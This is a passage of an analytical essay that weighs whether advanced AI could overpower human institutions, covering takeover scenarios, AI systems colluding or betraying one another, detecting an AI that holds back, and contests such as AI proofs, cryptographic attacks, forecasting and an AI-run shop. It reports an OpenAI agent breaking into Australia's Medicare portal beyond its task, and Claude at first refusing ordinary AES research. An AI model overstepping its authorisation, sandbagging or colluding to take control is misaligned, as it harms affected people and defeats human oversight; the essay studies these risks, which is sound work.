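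Davidson thought that people might catch an AI holding back by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and having human experts draw up their own list. If the experts thought of an excellent project that the AI had left out, people would have evidence that it was holding back and could train it to stop. Kokotajlo compared this to the public's dealings with OpenAI. Outside experts could list ten good reforms to its governance, but OpenAI's failure to make them would not convince the public that it was evil. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, answered that OpenAI probably would give way to the US government and most of civil society together, and that a company's staff have that sort of power over their own AI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company that distrusts its AI, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trust it. Davidson's test therefore needs someone in authority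 who is suspicious enough to run it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, doubts that people build defences in time. He asks why, if defensive AI normally keeps ahead, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots encourage.

| | What Buterin has to assume | What Kokotajlo has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of capability | Several independent organisations have AI near the front, and local authorities can use it. | Mergers and competition leave one or two centres of power. |
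| Lead time | Followers can install defences before the leader is ready to act. | A lead of some months is enough to defeat or sabotage the defences. |
| Trustworthiness | At least some capable defenders have AI that really works for them. | The strongest systems are all hostile, and the people in charge believe otherwise. |

Buterin is right that a takeover scenario has to explain why people's defences fall behind. Kokotajlo's explanation is coherent, but it depends on claims about mergers and about how hard it is to make AI trustworthy. Someone could reject those claims and still agree that the leading AI would be far cleverer than any person. Kokotajlo also conceded that events would probably be messier than the scenario, and that slower progress would leave more room for defences. Neither of them wants people to rely entirely on a single dominant AI. Buterin would spread capability more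 widely, but this protects people only if some of the extra systems are on their side. If abramdemski is right about shared training methods, most of the extra systems may conspire against people instead.

### The balance of power

Karnofsky argues in a 2022 essay that a balance of power between AI systems protects nobody if the systems have different goals from people and are willing to work together against them. The outcome would then depend on the number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. Many people are reassured that lots of companies and governments will have AI, because they expect each to stop the others from taking over. Karnofsky accepts this as a reasonable answer to many other frightening stories about new technology.

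In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky keeps this conclusion but puts more weight on the condition. Karnofsky guesses that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from AI systems' difficulty in coordinating, especially across companies. People would still be in great trouble if almost all the systems were trying to take over, even for different reasons. But in mid-2025 Karnofsky saw little sign of systems that seek power, though plenty behaved in ways their developers didn't want.

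In 2022, Karnofsky put all the AI systems on one side and people on the other. In 2025, he grouped people with the reasonably well-behaved systems against the rogue ones. The side with most of the resources usually wins. If the three most successful companies took decent precautions and their systems ran most of the economy, those systems could detect and obstruct the dangerous ones. Police forces generally keep order in this way, although they have to follow rules that criminals ignore.

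The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the most reckless company might have the best model, and that in some kinds of conflict a small attacker can do damage that a much larger defender can't prevent. Karnofsky agreed that this could happen but saw no reason to expect it by default. As the interview discloses, he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a stake in the idea that responsible companies make the world safer. The argument about resources is still fair, provided the well-behaved systems really are well behaved.

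Even hostile AI systems might not side with one another. Finnveden thinks several hostile superintelligences would probably join forces against people and divide the spoils, but another commenter suggested one of them might do better by betraying the rest. If three equal partners split the world, each would get a third, and people could offer one of them more than that for help against the other two. Davidson added that a single informer could expose the plot. People can also use legal institutions to make their promises believable, whereas plotters who are lying and breaking the law have less reason to trust each other. Revolutionaries often turn on one another for similar reasons.

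How much humans would have to offer an AI to inform on a plot depends on how much more the AI values a lot of resources than a few. Suppose three AIs have a 60% chance of taking everything and splitting it equally, and get nothing if they fail. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount expects to get a fifth of the total, so it would want at least that much to change sides. If each tenfold increase, starting from a trillionth of the total, were instead worth the same to the AI, it would change sides for less than a hundred-thousandth of the total.

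Finnveden doubts that people would make a believable offer of a large share, even if it would save them. At some level of AI capability, people would also be unable to tell which systems' accusations were true. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thinks that people could never hold a superintelligence to a bargain, because it would rig any checking tool it gave them. Davidson eventually agreed that superintelligent systems would become good at making useful deals, but people might well not. Bargaining therefore looks most promising with systems not far above human level, while people can still check what the systems say.

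### Safety in being scattered

Some of humanity's strength needs no coordination. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for any AI to be a conclusive extinction threat. The team looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change, and considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

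The team found that human extinction would be very hard to cause, but they could not rule it out. Some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon in the world. Disease and deliberate changes to the climate were plausible threats, but only if the AI overcame major obstacles. Communities would isolate themselves from an epidemic and move to places that were still habitable. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

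According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after the society that supported it had collapsed. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. The last would be hard for software that depends on people to run its power stations and make its chips.

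Being spread out protects people without any government giving an order, so it would work even if *h* were close to zero. But the study is about extinction, which is much harder for an AI to achieve than taking control. If a few thousand people survived near the poles, the AI would have failed to cause extinction, but the survivors would no longer be running the world. RAND's results are therefore much stronger evidence that killing everyone would be hard than that taking power would be.

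### Pizarro and the Inca

In a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo collected three historical cases in which a small force took control of a large society. In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men met the Inca emperor Atahualpa, whose army of tens of thousands was camped nearby, at Cajamarca in what is now Peru. They ambushed the emperor's escort, took him prisoner, collected a huge ransom in gold and silver, and executed him the following year. Kokotajlo argued that the conquistadors' technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but not enormously so, and that a small AI might therefore also be able to take over in favourable circumstances.

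Other factors make the Spanish lead in technology less important. An epidemic, probably of smallpox, seems to have reached the Inca before Pizarro did, and to have killed the previous emperor and his chosen heir. Two other sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa had only just won when the Spanish arrived. Peoples whom the Inca had conquered, such as the Cañari and the Huanca, joined the Spanish and supplied them with fighters and porters. More Spaniards also kept arriving, so the force that conquered the empire was larger than the first party of 168. Even then the conquest was slow. An Inca army besieged Cusco for months in 1536, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

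Kokotajlo's third case shows that disease can't explain every such victory. Between 1507 and 1515, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured Hormuz, Goa and Malacca with small fleets, although European diseases gave him no special advantage there. But these were ports that ships could supply and defend, and the Portuguese did not conquer the large states inland. After readers stressed the role of disease, Kokotajlo added that the lesson may apply only in times of chaos and disruption.

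Three victories are also weak evidence of how often small forces win. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them eventually reached safety in Mexico.

The Inca case is better evidence about the effects of division than about the effects of intelligence. The empire was far stronger than Pizarro's force, but a civil war had just exhausted it, and the Spanish held the one man at the top of its chain of command. An AI might not need an enormous lead over people if it arrived during a similar split, or if enough people thought they would gain by helping it. The lone soldier who can't take even a small city has no such help. On the other hand, Atahualpa knew almost nothing about the Spanish, whereas people build AI systems, can test them and have been arguing about the danger for decades. The modern world also has no single ruler whose capture would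 paralyse everyone.

### How long a government took to find out

An incident in 2026 gives a rough measure of how quickly institutions respond. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). The agent was running inside OpenAI, without the usual safeguards of public models, and had been asked to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian body, it took both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

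| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email. | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness. | 88 |
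| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. | 92 |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public. | 96 |

Bureaucracy accounts for little of the delay, because about 90% of the 92 days had passed before OpenAI told anyone in the government. Forlini (2026) stresses in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* that OpenAI didn't know about the breach for months. It found the breach only when it went back through billions of test and training runs, and then took another four weeks to email an inbox for tips from the public. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have notified the government sooner.

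*AI 2027* forecasts AI copies that think at 50 times human speed. At that speed, a copy would do more than twelve years of thinking in 92 days, and more than a year of thinking even in the nine days between the email and the prime minister's office.

Governments would probably respond much faster to an attack that did visible harm. No medical records leaked in this case, and Albanese said there had been no wider compromise of the country's networks. But the agent was only trying to finish a research task, and a system that was hiding, or waiting for others to join it, might go unnoticed for longer.

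Officials can practise how they would respond once they are informed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to recommend a response. Such practice could shorten the nine days that the news took to travel through the Australian government. To shorten the other 83 days, developers would have to watch their agents as they work and immediately report what they find.

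## Checking the estimate against contests already held

OpenAI's agent was not trying to beat the Australian government, so the Medicare breach tested only how quickly an institution notices an intruder. In other cases, AI has competed with people more directly. Its opponents have included whole research fields, teams of forecasters, the customers of a small shop and, when criminals use it, the staff who defend computer networks. Five questions help in working out what any such case means for the bar:

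1. Who was on each side? A mathematician working with an AI is a different contestant from an AI alone, and a "field" may be thousands of people or a dozen.
2. What tools did each side have? If only one side had the newest model, the result partly measures access to it.
3. How long had people tried, and how hard? A problem can stay open for decades because it is hard, or because most experts think that working on it is a waste of time.
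4. What did people contribute to the AI's result? This includes the earlier work it drew on as well as any guidance.
5. Could the opponent adapt? A theorem stays the same however often someone attacks it, but a bank changes its locks.

In a struggle for control, advanced AI would face people who can respond, so even spectacular wins over opponents that can't respond are weaker evidence of how such a struggle would go.

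### Problems that had defeated whole fields

Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many prime numbers lie below a given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that sets a tight limit on how wrong the estimate can be. Hundreds of papers and books explored what would follow from it, but nobody could prove it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and its 17 million lines are probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

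In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof a day later. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's shared library, and two tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs checked the reasoning.

The winning side was Claude and one specialist, Levent Alpöge, whose contribution mattered. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of the work. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to a similar setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The timeline in his letter covers less than six weeks and begins with a related announcement by OpenAI.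 Claude had also failed at the hypothesis earlier in the year, according to Anthropic, but that attempt raised the share of cases in which mathematicians could prove the hypothesis true from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled two other central conjectures in every dimension. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, concerns how little room a needle needs to turn round, and human mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional case until 2025. The proof was dated 18 October and a Lean version followed the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

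In the same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) overturned two beliefs about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of research had improved on these methods only slightly, without lowering either exponent. The paper lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the underlying algorithm, and the two researchers then simplified, strengthened and extended it.

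Both problems can be reduced to multiplying a tall, thin table of numbers by a short, wide one. The product is a huge square table, but only a small share of its entries are needed. Existing fast methods computed the whole table, and working out the required entries one at a time took even longer. Claude's algorithm uses a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, but skips the operations that affect only unwanted entries. With most fast multiplication methods this wouldn't save enough, but Coppersmith's uses an identity, found by Arnold Schönhage, whose structure makes the saving large enough. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed, so people seem to have been close to a solution.

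The practical gain is tiny. Cutting the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 divides the work by *n* to the power 0.0008. Even ignoring extra overhead, that saves less than 2% on a list of a billion numbers, and halving the work would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026), Buterin describes most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms as "galactic", meaning they would be faster only at sizes nobody will ever need.

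HAWK is a more practical case. It is a method for signing digital messages, designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US government standard. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes its designers as an international team that included Leo Ducas. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as people had thought.

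The person who ran the experiment had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several agents did the research. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, another worked out how to use it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that the attack worked. Copies of a model therefore don't always make the same mistakes.

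HAWK is weaker evidence than the Riemann hypothesis that AI can outdo a field, because two years is a short time and late failures are fairly normal in cryptography. Researchers had broken SIKE, a candidate in an earlier part of the same standards programme, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop. People might have found HAWK's weakness a year or two later without AI. But HAWK is better evidence about cost, since many organisations could afford $100,000.

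### One success that anyone can check

In these tasks, as in Grace's level-ten mathematics problem, a group does only as well as its best member, so an AI only mildly better than the best person would overtake all of society. The 2026 results don't establish how large the AI's lead was, but they confirm that having many people in a field does little to stop an AI from overtaking it when the task is to find one argument.

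Reliable checking increases this advantage. An AI that succeeded in only one attempt in a thousand would be useless as an adviser, because almost everything it proposed would be wrong. If it were writing proofs and a program could check them, it would need about a thousand attempts on average to find a correct one, and the failures would use only computing time. An AI plotting against people would have no such program to check its plans, and its failures could expose it. If each failed attempt had a 5% chance of exposing the plot, the chance of staying hidden through a hundred of them would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

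Anthropic's other result from July 2026 shows that checking an AI's work can take longer than producing it. Mythos sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, by a factor of 200 to 800. Nobody can run this attack in practice, so people had to confirm it by reasoning. Mythos found it in about a week, but two researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack was much easier to confirm because a computer can carry it out. Anthropic expects checking AI results to become a bottleneck for human researchers.

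Another advantage is breadth. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* sorts the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had the widest spread, equivalent to an even split across 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields, also the highest figure. A human team with that range would need many specialists who understood one another's work, whereas a model that has read the literature of every field can make the connections itself. One model would then replace some of the coordination that a research field normally provides. The evidence is thin, because Zador isn't a mathematician and produced the map automatically, only three of the proofs were human, and a proof of 17 million lines has more room than most to draw on different fields.

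People may also have put less effort into a problem than its age suggests. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes notes from two years earlier on why nearly everyone believed that 3SUM could not be solved faster. The notes cite many people's failed attempts and personal opinion. Such a belief gives researchers a good reason to work on something else. AI systems can inherit such beliefs too. Claude at first refused to look for a better attack on AES, saying that it was the most studied cipher of its kind and that there was nothing easy to find. It made progress only after a researcher told it to look for new ideas.

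### How much of the win belongs to earlier people

The AI systems won these contests with much human help, most of it already published. Researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would permit an attack, and Mythos found one that an attacker could use. The 3SUM algorithm modifies a method from 1982. It refutes so many hypotheses at once because researchers, seeking evidence that all the problems were hard, had spent years proving that a fast method for one would give fast methods for the others.

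AI developers have not always acknowledged such help. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026) also criticises OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work that the proof relies on.

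This matters for fairness and for the comparison with collective humanity. If most of the ideas came from people, it would be wrong to treat the whole proof as a measure of the AI's individual cognition. However, mathematicians in the field had the same papers for years and did not complete the proof. In terms of Grace's example, Alice now has Bob's library, and in mathematics she turns out to need little else. That answers part of the objection from accumulated knowledge, but only for work that requires no laboratory, factory or legal authority.

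Access to tools also explains some of the gap. Mythos had not been released when the HAWK attack appeared, as Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out, so most of HAWK's reviewers could not have used it. Reviewers with such models will probably find this kind of weakness earlier. People already use AI to check one another's work. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, another mathematician posted a draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had attempted a related result without AI. Readers using several AI models reported problems in the draft within hours, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

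De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that the machine proofs have not done so. A code-breaking attack works whether or not anyone understands it, so this objection does not show that AI is a less capable opponent. It does suggest a problem for the human side, because people who can't follow an AI's results will find it harder to build on them without the AI's help.

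Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself. Williams thinks this ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Solving a mathematical problem also gives the solver little direct power. Even the Riemann proof provides no way to break encryption that relies on large prime numbers.

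### Forecasters and persuaders

Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting and persuasion to test their view that AI will not greatly outperform people who use tools. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams, and especially when the teams have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

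Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score. They count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the forecaster's probability, and square the difference. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, its running comparison of people and AI. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081 after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. The best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The square roots of these scores show that the superforecasters typically missed by about 28 percentage points and the model by about 32. The institute extended the trend and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

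Prediction markets and forecasting websites combine many people's forecasts, which makes them harder to beat than most of their users. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI system that searched for news before answering. The system's average error (Brier score) was 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowds on the same questions. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, ahead of most of the hundreds of human entrants, which is a lower standard than beating their combined forecast.

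The forecasting part of the prediction still held in late 2025, but people's lead over AI was shrinking. The models tested then are now several generations old, so it would be unwise to count the prediction as a success based on their scores. A tie would also be consistent with the prediction, since Narayanan and Kapoor said only that AI would not meaningfully outperform people. And if the human team may consult the AI, the prediction is hard to refute, an objection oliviahelens makes to their wider view.

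Neither human forecasters nor Claude did well at predicting when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved. Williams reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. A 10% forecast for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.81. Metaculus users expected a proof in about 2035. In a test that asked about a 40-day window, Claude gave a chance of 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. The questions differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the forecasters.

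Markets did not look especially efficient either. The following week, a real-money market on whether anyone would resolve another famous problem, P versus NP, before 2028 jumped from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thought the old price had been too low and the new one was an overreaction. If he could reliably spot such errors, the market would fail Arbital's test of epistemic efficiency. Heavily traded share prices are much harder to beat than prices in a small market on a mathematical problem.

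The prediction looks weaker for persuasion. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people answered a quiz for money while a human or an AI tried to influence their answers. The AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was more persuasive than the humans, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, both when it argued for right answers and when it argued for wrong ones. People who accepted a wrong answer lost the chance of a bonus, so the AI led some of them to act against their interests. The experiment counts against the prediction but doesn't settle it, because the stakes were small and the human persuaders had no special training. A fair test would use professionals such as salespeople or negotiators.

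### Running a shop

*Project Vend* (June 2025) describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, while people did the physical work. It found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15.

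Unlike a theorem, the customers could adapt. Once some learned that Claude would agree to discounts, they asked for more. One clever answer would not be enough, and a strong individual mind would need to notice that the same people kept exploiting it.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop used newer models, expanded to other cities and mostly stopped losing money. Better record-keeping and fixed procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, helped a lot, while an AI "chief executive" that supervised the shopkeeper helped much less. An AI business, like a human one, seems to gain from good routines. But when journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the shop in their own office that month, they talked it into giving away much of its stock, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

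Nobody ran a matching shop with a human manager, so the trials can't measure how far behind people the AI was. They also used models that are about a year old or more, and a shop this small had no serious competitors. The trials are most useful as evidence of what made the work hard. The AI had plenty of knowledge about retailing from the start, but it was bad at applying it consistently when people pushed for exceptions. A firm or government with determined opponents would face much more of this pressure.

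### Attackers with AI against working defences

Computer security is the contest closest to a real struggle, because both sides adapt and losses are costly. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), the agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

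Figures from Japan suggest the rise may be roughly eightfold. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the figures do not separate those from the rest. They also count reports, which can arrive in batches when one supplier's breach affects many customers.

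The British finding partly supports the critics, because ordinary defences that people developed over decades still work against attackers who have AI. But no attacker in these cases needed superhuman cognition to get in, because so many organisations had not put those defences in place. How capable an attacker must be to harm a particular hospital or company depends on what that organisation has done to protect itself, which may be far less than humanity knows how to do.

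More attacks also raise the standard a defender has to meet, even if they are no more skilled. Suppose a firm faces 100 serious attempts a year, stops 99% of them and suffers one breach. If attempts rise eightfold and its defences stay the same, it will suffer eight. To get back to one, it would have to stop 99.875%. AI can also help defenders by finding faults before attackers do, but somebody still has to install the repairs.

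HAWK is an example of defenders responding in good time. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they withdrew HAWK the day after publication in July, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Withdrawing it was easy because nobody was yet using it to protect anything. If a widely used system had a flaw, millions of machines would need updating while attackers worked from the same information.

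In the British cases, people chose the targets and kept the proceeds. These attacks are therefore contests between groups of humans with tools, and they provide little evidence about AI systems that pursue their own aims. They are better evidence about the defences such systems would meet.

The table sorts the contests by kind of task, together with some cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Kind of task | Could the opponent adapt? | What it shows about the bar |
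|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis and local smoothing | Best-member, with reliable checking | No | AI can overtake an entire field at finding one argument, at least with the field's published work to draw on. |
| 3SUM and APSP | Best-member, with reliable checking | No | A new use of a known method can overturn a belief that many experts held. The practical advantage may be close to nothing. |
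| HAWK | Best-member; a computer can run the attack | Yes, by withdrawing the design | About $100,000 of AI work can beat two years of expert review. |
| Search by about 950 agents; software rewrites | Parallel, with checkable results | No | Copies can replace a great deal of labour when people set the goal. |
| Breast-cancer screening | Parallel | No | Tools raise the human side, though the trial did not test AI alone. |
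| Forecasting | Averaged judgement | The events mostly don't react, but rival forecasters can improve | Skilled groups were still ahead in late 2025, by a shrinking margin. |
| Persuasion | One person at a time | Yes, within a short conversation | AI has passed paid amateurs. Trained professionals are a higher bar. |
| AI-run shop | Many linked decisions | Yes | Broad knowledge is not enough against customers who look for weaknesses. Routines help. |
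| Cyberattacks in autumn 2026 | Conjunctive for the defenders | Yes, but unevenly | Where organisations neglect known defences, the bar is low even for unoriginal attackers. |
| Medicare breach | Noticing an intruder | Yes, after a long delay | Defenders can't use their strength until they know that something has happened. |
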